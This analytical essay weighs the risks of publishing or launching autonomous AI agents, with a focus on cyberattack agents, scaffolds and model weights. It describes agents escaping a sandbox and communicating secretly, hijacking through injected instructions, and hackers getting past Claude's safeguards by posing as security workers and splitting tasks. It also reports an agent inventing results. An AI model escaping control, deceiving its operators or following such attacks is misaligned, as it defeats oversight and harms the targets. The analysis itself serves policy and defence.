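An agent can recover from a failed attack by itself, and it can also take over time-consuming work that used to limit even skilled criminals. To write a good phishing email (one that tricks somebody into giving up a password), an attacker has to search the target's social media and tailor the message to them. A criminal can do this by hand for only a limited number of people a day, but an agent can do it for thousands.

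One objection is that automated toolkits already did part of this. Metasploit let users pick attack code from a menu instead of writing it, and Arbaugh and colleagues were already blaming automation for widespread break-ins in 2000. The objection is strong on skill but weaker on labour, because a toolkit automates only the steps its programmers foresaw, while an agent can handle some that they didn't.

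Narayanan and Kapoor use the phishing example to argue against relying on a model's safeguards. None of the steps is malicious by itself, and a model asked for a persuasive email can't tell marketing from fraud. The harm comes from how the attacker's "orchestration code" combines the steps. They conclude that defences belong where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training.

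This is a good argument for letting people have models, but it weakens the case for publishing a finished attacking agent, because doing so would give away the orchestration code. Restricting that code is also difficult. An honest marketing agent would carry out most of the same steps, so a rule that restricted the criminal's code might also restrict the marketer's.

Defenders also get the skill and labour. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Google's use of language models to improve fuzzing, in which software feeds a program unexpected inputs until it fails. They want people to judge the risk in each field by the balance between attack and defence, not by the strength of attacks alone. That seems right, but they support their optimism about the balance with examples, not measurements.

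Existing tests don't compare attackers with defenders either. ExploitBench and CAISI's assessments measured how well models attack, and Project Glasswing's total counts flaws that defenders found. To do that, researchers would have to give the same agent to attackers and defenders of the same systems, and include the time defenders need to write and install repairs. Until somebody reports such results for autonomous systems, a confident claim that agents favour one side is mostly a guess.

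Agents weaken one argument for publishing, that few people can misuse a dangerous release. The argument would fail completely for an agent that let any beginner break into a company by typing the company's name. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 is such an agent, since Anthropic's most worrying results came from sessions with skilled researchers. The problem also wouldn't be unique to agents, because Metasploit's BlueKeep code had already helped people who couldn't have written it.

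A beginner with a toolkit often gets stuck, which protects other people, but if she launches an agent, it may not get stuck, and she may be unable to tell when it is doing something terrible. This risk weakens the case for letting anyone run anything but doesn't defeat it, because she can still turn the agent off, and an ordinary attack program can also go wrong when run by someone who doesn't understand it.

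### An agent acts without a further human choice

After somebody launches an agent, there may be no later moment when a person looks at what comes next and refuses.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of such moments with a false alarm from 1980. American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews ran to their stations. People found the mistake by comparing warning systems, but a machine with authority to fire back might have fired before they found it.

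One case against fully autonomous agents is based on a review of agent products, industry surveys and research. It groups the dangers by how they change as people hand over control. Some, such as plausible false statements, come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. Others grow with autonomy, and the most serious of these concern safety, because an agent can combine individually harmless steps into a harmful action.

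The highest level of autonomy adds a security problem. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for instance, prevent it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create vulnerabilities they didn't anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues say they found no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against this risk.

That last claim is too strong unless Mitchell and colleagues mean something quite narrow by full autonomy. Programmers like coding agents because the agents write and run code. Mitchell and colleagues may intend to exclude agents whose code stays within limits set by a person, since they object to code "beyond predefined constraints". Then their argument depends on how well the limits hold, and OpenAI's sandbox did not hold in July 2026.

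Mitchell and colleagues object to a level of autonomy, whoever has the code. They don't oppose openness. A companion post from Hugging Face, where they worked, calls open-source development a possible counterweight to a few powerful companies. It suggests that a community can check an agent's behaviour and make it harder for a company to sacrifice privacy or truthfulness for profit. But open code also makes an agent's level of autonomy easy to change. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the highest level with two short commands, one to create code and one to execute it, and a recipient could add something similar to an agent designed to have less autonomy.

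The obvious reply is that someone still launches the agent, gives it a goal and grants it permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor strengthen this reply by pointing out that approving every action is only one form of control, and an extreme one. Reviewers tend to approve actions without checking them, or their employer loses business to a less careful competitor. An operator can instead give the agent only the access it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically when it crosses a threshold.

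These measures address much of the worry about careful operators. A good circuit breaker could have helped the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when faulty software lost it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. Gwern cites the case as an example of what happens when a business can't put many people between its software and the market. But a criminal who downloads an agent has no reason to install a circuit breaker, and can remove any that came with it.

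A different objection, from an essay in Breakthrough Journal, is that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. This is true, and a good reason not to ignore ordinary software, but it doesn't help answer the question here, which is whether a person still decides.

When someone publishes an agent, the premise still holds, because a user has to start the agent. But the argument is weaker, because that one decision can lead to harm to people the user never thought of.

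If an agent chooses its own targets and nobody reviews them, the operator who launched it can't say that a person decided on each use of it. She decided to start the agent, but the agent chose whom to attack. How far the claim fails depends on how she runs the agent. If she really considers every attack before it happens, the agent is no different from a toolkit in this respect.

### An agent may outlast its operator's interest or control

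An agent with a standing goal may keep running after its operator has forgotten it, lost the password, or tried and failed to stop it. If someone finds a fault in the agent and publishes a fix, there may be no one to install it on a forgotten copy.

An agent needs computing power, accounts and money, and somebody has to provide them. A scaffold that calls a company's model stops working when the company cancels the account. Even at the low rate Anthropic paid to run GLM-5.3-Flash, an agent working day and night would cost a little over $1,800 a month. A criminal gang could easily pay that, but most people would notice the charge on their credit card bill.

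An agent that can break into computers might steal what it needs to run. Criminals already take over other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, as some did with the BlueKeep code. An ordinary laptop would be no use for running one of the largest models, but the agent could much more easily use a small model or a stolen password for a hosted one.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, where a system acts against what its developer or user intended. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved that uncertainty. They also expect organisations to test a system in unimportant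 settings before giving it access to anything consequential.

The attack on Hugging Face the following year was evidence against that expectation, because the agents got access that nobody had given them. It is weaker evidence about persistence. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents ran in a poorly secured sandbox with a virtually unlimited computing budget, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. They escaped from the sandbox but did not have to find their own money.

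For publishing, the argument that flaws can be repaired later is weaker, but it doesn't fail. Some copies won't be repaired, as happened with many browsers and document readers, but whoever pays for a copy can usually stop it.

The argument would fail completely for launching an agent if the agent could get the resources it needs to keep running and nobody could turn it off. An agent that its operator has forgotten doesn't meet that condition, because the company that hosts it can shut it down. Cloud companies could help by estimating from their records how often operators lose track of agents and how long those agents keep running.

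### Many copies share the same faults

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly during the year. If the agents are different and fail independently, about ten will fail, and there is practically no chance that 100 will. If all the companies run the same agent and any fault affects every copy, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fail and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail together. The average is ten failures in both cases, but banks, hospitals and repair firms can cope with ten at a time much better than with 1,000.

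Attackers can also exploit a shared fault. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to send out confidential information. Words that hijack one copy of an agent will probably hijack many others. Gwern expected fears of this sort, such as somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones, to slow the adoption of agents.

Widely used software has the same problem, though. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no agent involved. Harm can also build up without a dramatic failure. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They use it to illustrate harms they expect more agentic systems to cause, but the landlords were using fairly ordinary software, so the example is equally good evidence that tools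 can cause these harms.

Agents may still differ from tools, because copies of an agent can affect one another. Breakthrough Journal reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated secretly on message boards, whereas one Windows computer crashing doesn't cause another to crash. The Hugging Face post, written 18 months earlier, said it was unclear what would happen when agents acted on one another's outputs.

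Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a single company whose agent controls nearly every consumer device, since one misbehaving agent could then destroy data everywhere. They see the concentration of power as the larger problem and want capable AI in more hands. They concede that encouraging open-source AI would be the wrong policy if superintelligent systems could get out of control. Spreading out ownership also doesn't remove a shared fault, because 1,000 independent groups that download the same agent all get the same flaw. Open code lets them change the agent or connect it to a different model, but how much protection this gives depends on how many groups do so.

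Open code should also help people find the fault, but with an agent the code may not be enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that carry out scientific research, most of them in computing. Of these, 83 per cent had open code, but only 38 per cent came with the seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Without these, a reader can study any code that was released but can't properly check whether a particular run happened as its makers claim.

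This is a small sample of one kind of agent, and publishers could fix the problem by releasing more. Older "robot scientists", which ran biology experiments on yeast, recorded their hypotheses in a form others could check. The scientist's argument that publication lets others repeat the work is therefore weaker for many current agents, but it can still hold for agents if publishers release enough.

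The argument from spreading power also weakens for publishing, because its premise is false when everyone relies on the same code, whether that code is an agent or an ordinary program. The argument does not support one operator launching 1,000 copies of an agent, because that operator keeps all the power. If 1,000 operators launch one copy each, the argument is still weaker, because they all rely on the same agent.

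### Responsibility becomes hard to assign

If someone uses a toolkit to break into a hospital's computers, the person who chose the hospital is to blame. Blame is harder to assign when an agent does the same thing. The operator may have asked for something harmless, the publisher wrote general-purpose code, another company trained the model, and a stranger may have written the web page that misdirected the agent. Chan and colleagues discuss earlier work on a "responsibility gap" between engineers and what their systems do, which arises because people who design autonomous systems are far removed from the consequences.

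The same holds for other complex products. When an airliner crashes, investigators have to consider the manufacturer, the airline, the mechanics and the suppliers of parts, but they don't hold the aeroplane itself responsible. Chan and colleagues agree that calling a system an agent does not shift any moral responsibility from people to the machine. They use the word because they think it is a mistake to assume that developers fully control what their systems do. They compare developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring if an employee causes harm.

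The comparison to an employer fits operators better than publishers. An employer can interview an applicant and ask for references, and an operator can test an agent before giving it passwords. The publisher of an agent is more like someone who trained the employee years ago and doesn't know who hired them. People may blame the publisher anyway. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, respondents judging fictional robots tended to hold the developers responsible.

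Some harms will be much easier to trace than others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done. An agent that breaks into a particular company is more like the car, because investigators can look for the account it used and the person who paid for it. If thousands of agents each pushed up a price slightly, the harm would be harder to trace, as it is with social media.

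Launching an agent makes responsibility easier to assign than publishing does, as long as investigators can find the operator, because the operator set the goal, granted the permissions and could have monitored the agent. If the operator is anonymous, responsibility is hard to assign, but the same is true when anonymous people use ordinary tools. The argument is weaker for published agents, since more people are involved between publication and the harm, and each knows less about what the others did. It would fail only if agents regularly caused harm that nobody could trace to anyone's wrongdoing. Even then, a legislature could decide in advance who has to pay, as many have done for defective products.

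## Is the agent in the model or in the code around it?

An agent usually has at least two makers, the developer who trained the model and the programmer who wrote the scaffold, and each decides separately what to publish. If nearly all of an agent's ability is in the model, a developer who publishes only the weights has more or less published an agent. If much of it is in the scaffold, the programmer could slow people down by keeping the code private.

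### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that crashes when somebody enters a date. The scaffold sends the model the task, general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a proposed action, perhaps a command to open the file that handles dates. The scaffold checks whether the reply is a usable command, a final answer or neither. If it is a command, the scaffold runs it and sends the output back to the model, along with a record of everything so far. The model then proposes the next action, such as changing a line and running the tests. The loop ends when the model reports that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

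The model retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold sends it again. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists other jobs a scaffold may do, including shortening a long record, retrying failed actions, checking results and asking a person for permission.

A basic scaffold does very little of this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used one called mini-swe-agent, which gives the model a single tool, the command line. Its makers advertise it as a 100-line agent. It can be that short because the command line gives access to the other programs on the machine and the model makes the decisions. The code only has to call the model, run the command it returns and add the output to the record. A competent programmer could write that in an afternoon, or ask a model to write it.

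### What training adds

Developers now train models to work in this loop. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on an earlier model in the GLM series, describes new methods of reinforcement learning for agents, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A model trained this way can learn to plan, notice that a command has failed and try something else, so programmers no longer have to write as much of that into the scaffold.

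Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training on general text. The company ran most of its agent tests in Claude Code, a scaffold made by its competitor Anthropic, so the model can evidently do well without a scaffold made by Z.ai.

That is a company's account of its own work, but the scores of its earlier models are consistent with it. The technology company noze, in an article also called *GLM-5.3*, gives their scores on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. In Claude Code, GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7 per cent, according to results Z.ai submitted. The two models also share a base, so nearly all of the improvement probably came from later training.

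In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. He ran them in Claude Code, then examined whether the scaffold could make a difference. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. The other open models trailed Opus on harder software, but a good scaffold closed most of the gap. Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than a model's architecture. His results suggest that training and scaffolding can partly substitute for each other, so a scaffold helps most when a model hasn't yet learned to do what the scaffold does.

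### Changing only the scaffold

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds: mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of tasks solved by each combination of model and scaffold.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
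| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7 per cent and the choice of task 32 per cent. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next. The scaffold and model figures are small partly because the models solved nearly every task and had little room to improve. But even on the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 whichever scaffold it had, while Inkling, the weakest model, solved between 21 and 32. The scaffold made more difference to token use. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in Pi as in mini-swe-agent.

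Zhang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, twice each, and found that changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. GLM-5.1's score rose from 52.5 per cent in the simplest scaffold to 65.5 per cent in the fullest, and the other two models each gained 8.5 percentage points.

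The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues picked models close together on a leaderboard, so changing the model could hardly have made much difference, and they limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. Their simplest scaffold was also deliberately poor, with wordy tool descriptions and no way to retry a failed action. Dan and colleagues used three scaffolds built for real work.

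For someone deciding what to publish, a more useful measure than either ratio is how much worse a person with the weights would do with only a simple scaffold. In these two studies, the loss ranges from 0.2 percentage points for Kimi K3 to 13 for GLM-5.1, whereas a person with a scaffold and no model has no agent.

The loss also seems to be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent of the tasks on one programming test, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and some of that spread may come from differences between the two models. PentesterLab (2026) describes a team called Winfunc that is removing parts of its flaw-finding scaffold because newer models can do more of the reasoning themselves.

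### How far $36 improves an agent

Someone who downloads an agent's parts can also improve them. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could achieve with the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, an AI processor, costing less than $36. They connected an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters to an existing scaffold and tested the agent on 36 puzzles from a security competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58 per cent of them with one attempt at each.

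They then tried five changes:

- more attempts at each puzzle
- more steps in each attempt
- letting the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successes
- letting the model redesign the scaffold

The agent's only outside help was learning whether it had solved a puzzle. Rewriting the instructions produced the best result within the budget, with over 81 per cent of the puzzles solved, more than 40 per cent above the starting point.

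That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the starting figure is for one attempt and the final figure is for several. An agent that solves a puzzle on 30 per cent of its attempts has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), even though its ability hasn't changed. The gains were smaller without retries, and attackers can't always retry, since a failed attempt may lock an account.

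The last change on the list matters most for publishing scaffolds. The model proposed new designs, saw their scores on practice puzzles, and proposed more. Progress was erratic, but the best new designs beat the original, and no person had to know how to build a better scaffold. The model was from 2024, so a strong model from 2026 could presumably do more.

### Is reliability over long tasks harder to copy?

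Many people who build agents would object that a dependable system is harder to build than a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues argue that reliability over a long task comes from the scaffold, which controls what information the model gets and how soon it gets feedback on a mistake. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but in their view it doesn't improve what happens after one.

Both the model and the scaffold, the code around it, can affect how often an agent finishes a job. Suppose a job has 32 steps, the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the agent finishes 0.95³² of its jobs, or 19 per cent. A scaffold that catches and repairs half the mistakes raises this to 44 per cent. Training the model to get 99 per cent of steps right raises it to 72 per cent without any help from the scaffold, and repairing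 half of the remaining mistakes then adds only another 13 percentage points. Even a basic scaffold shows the model error messages, so a good model can often repair its own mistakes.

Training may not completely replace scaffolds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) raises the possibility that a model would have to be larger to do without a scaffold what a smaller model does through repeated calls.

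In a study published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how open models handle long jobs. It gave models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one hacking skill, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack, and AISI estimates an expert would need 20 hours to do it. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models released four months before it, but on the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

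We would expect the longer lag if open developers were slower to copy whatever long tasks require. But AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a better scaffold might have helped. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the models.

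CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) independently supports the narrow result. It also found that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, the four-month-old model, in hacking ability.

People who build scaffolds have also offered evidence that they matter. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared systems at finding one kind of security flaw, using a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent with only a prompt, while Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 per cent. Semgrep had an obvious interest in that result. Niels Provos, a security researcher, says in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that he found previously unknown flaws by running ordinary commercial models and GLM-5.1 in his own scaffold. He concludes that the ability to find such flaws lies partly in the scaffold.

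A scaffold can't make up for a model that is too weak, though. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test in which several models found neither of two flaws, and mostly still failed after researchers pointed them to the right part of the file.

Good scaffolding can be hard to work out but easy to copy. Zhang and colleagues report that the software company Vercel raised one agent's success rate from 80 to 100 per cent by cutting its tools from 15 to two. Vercel had to discover this, but anyone who reads about it can make the same change in minutes. Cloudflare calls the scaffold "the bit that lasts". It began its flaw-finding system with about 450 lines of instructions and says most of the value is still in the prompts. Checking an agent's results is harder to copy, because people often have to do it. According to the noze article, researchers using CyberGym to look for new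 flaws had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine.

### What this means for publishing each part

A developer who publishes the weights of a model trained for long tasks therefore releases most of an agent. The recipient still needs hardware and a scaffold, but good scaffolds are free to download and a basic one is easy to write.

The scaffold also contains many of the restraints on an agent. Zhang and colleagues count permissions, limits on side effects and requests for human approval among its parts. Someone who downloads weights and writes a 100-line loop can leave all of these out and keep nearly all of the agent's ability.

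Keeping an ordinary scaffold private protects almost no one when a capable model is available. Publishing a specialised scaffold matters more, because it saves other people the trial and error that went into it, and so helps those with the least skill. How much a published scaffold adds depends on the model. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a scaffold meant to let models with as few as two billion parameters complete real tasks on a personal computer. If it works well, publishing it could add more than publishing another scaffold for GLM-5.3, since small models need the help and many more people can run them privately.

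Defenders benefit from published scaffolds too. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that turned to an open scaffold and open models after closed models refused to check the team's own software.

Both the model and its scaffold, the code around it, can become more capable after release. The survey reports that the same small scaffold, mini-swe-agent, solved 52.8 per cent of one set of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 per cent with Opus 4.5. Published scaffolds such as Auto-GPT and OpenClaw also improve when users connect them to better models, so testing a scaffold before release can't measure what it will eventually be able to do. Testing model weights before release has the same limit, because other people can keep writing better scaffolds for them.

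## Do researchers publish the attacking agents they build, and who uses them?

Academic researchers have been building agents that break into computers since 2023, usually by writing a scaffold for someone else's model. Many of them want to automate penetration testing because skilled testers are scarce. But anyone who obtains such an agent can use it to attack a company that hasn't agreed to a test. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined how researchers discussed and responded to that danger in 54 papers on these agents.

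### How Happe and Cito chose and coded the papers

Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, of TU Wien, build such agents themselves. They included a system if one or more language models chose and carried out attacks in a loop, even if a person had to approve each command. The agent had to be the paper's main contribution, and the paper had to include results from running it. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only solve competition puzzles or write exploits.

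On 8 June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers they found. Scopus misses many preprints, so they also checked 186 papers that cited either of two early works in the field, and kept 19 more. They wrote one of those early works, and five of the 54 papers they kept are also theirs.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points, most of them taken from the 2026 rules of six security conferences and from the Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. The points included whether a paper mentioned misuse, how its authors kept the agent under control during the experiment, what they released, and whether they advised defenders. On most points a paper could score explicit, partial or absent. Happe scored the papers and discussed doubtful cases with Cito. Two language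 models then scored the papers again, and the two men reviewed every disagreement.

### What the papers reported

Thirty-one papers (57 per cent) acknowledged that people could misuse their agent, but only eight (15 per cent) reported a concrete measure against misuse. Happe and Cito counted four kinds of measure: telling a software maker about a new flaw, telling a model's developer about a way around its safeguards, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. In four of the eight papers, restricting access was the only measure.

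| What the authors said they released | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The source code | 21 | 39% |
| No code, but the prompts that direct the attack | 6 | 11% |
| Nothing, or access for selected people, for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| No statement about availability | 23 | 43% |

Half of the papers therefore gave readers something they could use in an attack. Authors who released code or prompts mentioned misuse more often than the others (70 per cent against 44), so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain most of the releases. Some of them presumably thought the benefits outweighed the harms, but only four of the 54 papers compared the two and explained the decision to go ahead.

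The gap between 57 and 15 per cent depends heavily on what counts as a measure. Publishing an agent with a paragraph of specialised advice counts, but keeping it private without comment does not. Counting general advice, such as installing patches, raises the 15 per cent to 33. Happe and Cito also tried the most generous assumptions they could, treating every silent author as withholding the code on purpose and every author who protected the laboratory as aware of misuse. Under those assumptions, 96 per cent recognised the danger and 70 per cent acted on it.

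Most of the agents automate attacks that defenders already know, so general advice may be useful. Only one paper reported a new flaw, and the researchers told the affected product's maker.

Ninety-one per cent of the papers described at least one precaution, such as running the agent on an isolated network, making a person confirm its commands or telling it which machines to leave alone. These precautions keep the researchers' own agent from harming strangers, but they offer little protection against other people's copies, because recipients can remove them. Only 31 per cent of the papers gave any advice for defenders, and 7 per cent gave advice specific to language models.

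In nine papers, researchers also got around the safeguards of the models they used, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think the practice has become so normal that authors don't consider it worth reporting. They trace it to the two early works, including their own. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make the agent more dangerous.

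Happe and Cito judge only what the papers report. Researchers may have warned a developer privately or kept an agent secret without explaining why. Most of the papers are also older than the conference rules Happe and Cito compared them with. The audit doesn't show whether anyone has used one of these agents in a crime.

### Conference rules on ethics and on sharing code

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so conference rules strongly influence what they release. USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers, required an ethics appendix in papers for its 2026 security conference. Authors had to list everyone the work might affect, describe the harms they had and hadn't reduced, and explain separately why they did the research and why they were publishing it. According to the guidelines, not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

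The same conference required authors to share their code and data. Under its USENIX rules, the organisers could reject an accepted paper if its authors withheld their code without a satisfactory reason. One acceptable reason was to keep attackers from using a method before defences were in place. That exception suits a newly found software flaw, because authors can release their code once the software company has patched it. It is harder to apply to an agent, because no single patch protects people from it and it's unclear when authors should release it.

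Other leading conferences have similar but not identical rules, according to the instructions for authors in the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* and the NDSS Symposium's call.

| Conference | Discussion of ethics | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required | Authors must share them or explain why not |
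| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Authors must share them or explain why not |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | Required, but may say "None" | Sharing strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises ethical concerns | Authors must share them or explain why not |
| NDSS 2026 | Authors must address possible harms | Sharing strongly encouraged |

For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but still requires the one on sharing. Authors must therefore explain why they withhold an agent, but they only have to explain why they publish one if reviewers ask. Reviewers still consider ethics and can reject a paper over it. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to reserve it for work with new or substantial risks. That seems reasonable for most security research, but it relies on reviewers to recognise that an attacking agent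 is risky.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a more specific rule for 2027, which asks anyone presenting a new tool, including a new mode of attack, to discuss in detail how people could use it for harm. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will do much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and help for defenders.

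### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams competed to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. Before the final, DARPA announced that all the finalists would release their systems under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative.

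DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) named Team Atlanta the winner on 8 August 2025. According to MeriTalk, the systems in the final round found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the teams submitted 11 workable patches.

CyberScoop reported that four of the seven systems were public that day. ARPA-H, the partner agency for health research, said in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that a fifth had followed and that the last two would be released within weeks. It also promised to release competition data. One of the public systems was Buttercup, which came second. Its developer, the security company Trail of Bits (2025), invited people with code to protect to get in touch.

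These systems are agents, and they are dual-use because attackers and maintainers can run them on the same open-source code. But an attacker gets less from them than from the agents in Happe and Cito's audit. Competitors had to submit evidence that a flaw exists and a patch to remove it, not a way into somebody's network. The patch is useful mainly to defenders, although maintainers still have to review it and users have to install it.

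The best-documented results since then come from the teams themselves. According to a summary on the programmers' news site daily.dev, the competition has led to the discovery of 27 confirmed flaws in real projects, including cURL, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. The summary also says that one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that the Open Source Security Foundation has set up a group to maintain and develop the systems. In 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the systems were much cheaper to run than Claude Mythos and could therefore help many more organisations. They are also available to programmers whom Anthropic didn't select for Project Glasswing.

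A team could have found the same flaws with a system it kept private, so these totals don't show what publishing achieved. The foundation's group is better evidence, because people outside the teams can maintain the code only if they have it. Results from maintainers who downloaded a system and fixed their own software would be stronger evidence, but such results are hard to find. No well-known attack has involved one of the systems, though an attacker who used one to find a flaw would have no reason to mention it.

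### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group of hackers was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. The hackers worked for or with the Chinese state, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful.

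Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of each intrusion. People chose the targets and gave approval at important points, such as before the agent attacked a system or took data out of it. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If the shorter times go together, and so do the longer ones, the person did 3 to 4 per cent of the work by time, but it was the person who decided to attack.

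The hackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools for penetration testing. The code they wrote themselves mostly connected these tools to Claude and tracked what it had done. They got past Claude's safeguards at first by pretending to work for security companies and splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims.

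The agent also made up results, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the campaign used 2025 models, and newer ones may make such mistakes less often.

Outsiders questioned much of this account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Martin Zugec, of the security company Bitdefender, told the BBC that the claims were bold and speculative and came without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get models to do so much when other users often find them frustrating. Anthropic first announced that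 the agent had made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands in total, often several per second.

Anthropic sells Claude to defenders, and it used the report to argue that they need such models. But it also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that its agent had invented results, which makes its product look worse. Only Anthropic has the full records, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure is the company's estimate of its own product's work, and it's unclear what the percentage counts. It is safer to conclude that the agent did most of the routine labour while people kept control over the choice of targets.

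### HexStrike AI and Villager

The hackers in that campaign had to write the code that connected Claude to their tools. In 2025 other programmers were already publishing code that does much the same thing, and security companies issued warnings about two examples.

HexStrike AI, an open-source project by the security researcher Muhammad Osama, lets a language model supplied by the user operate more than 150 existing security tools. On 26 August 2025 Citrix announced flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many organisations use to manage network traffic and remote access. A week later the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to exploit the flaws with HexStrike AI. Some claimed to have succeeded, and some were offering vulnerable machines for sale.

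Those claims of success come from anonymous criminals and were reported by Check Point, which sells protection against such attacks. Check Point did not identify any victim of an attack that used HexStrike AI. It warned that the software could cut the time needed for an attack from days to less than ten minutes, but it did not base this on measurements of real attacks. When Citrix announced the flaws, it said that attackers were already exploiting one of them. This was before the forum discussions that Check Point described, so some of the later attacks would probably have happened without HexStrike AI.

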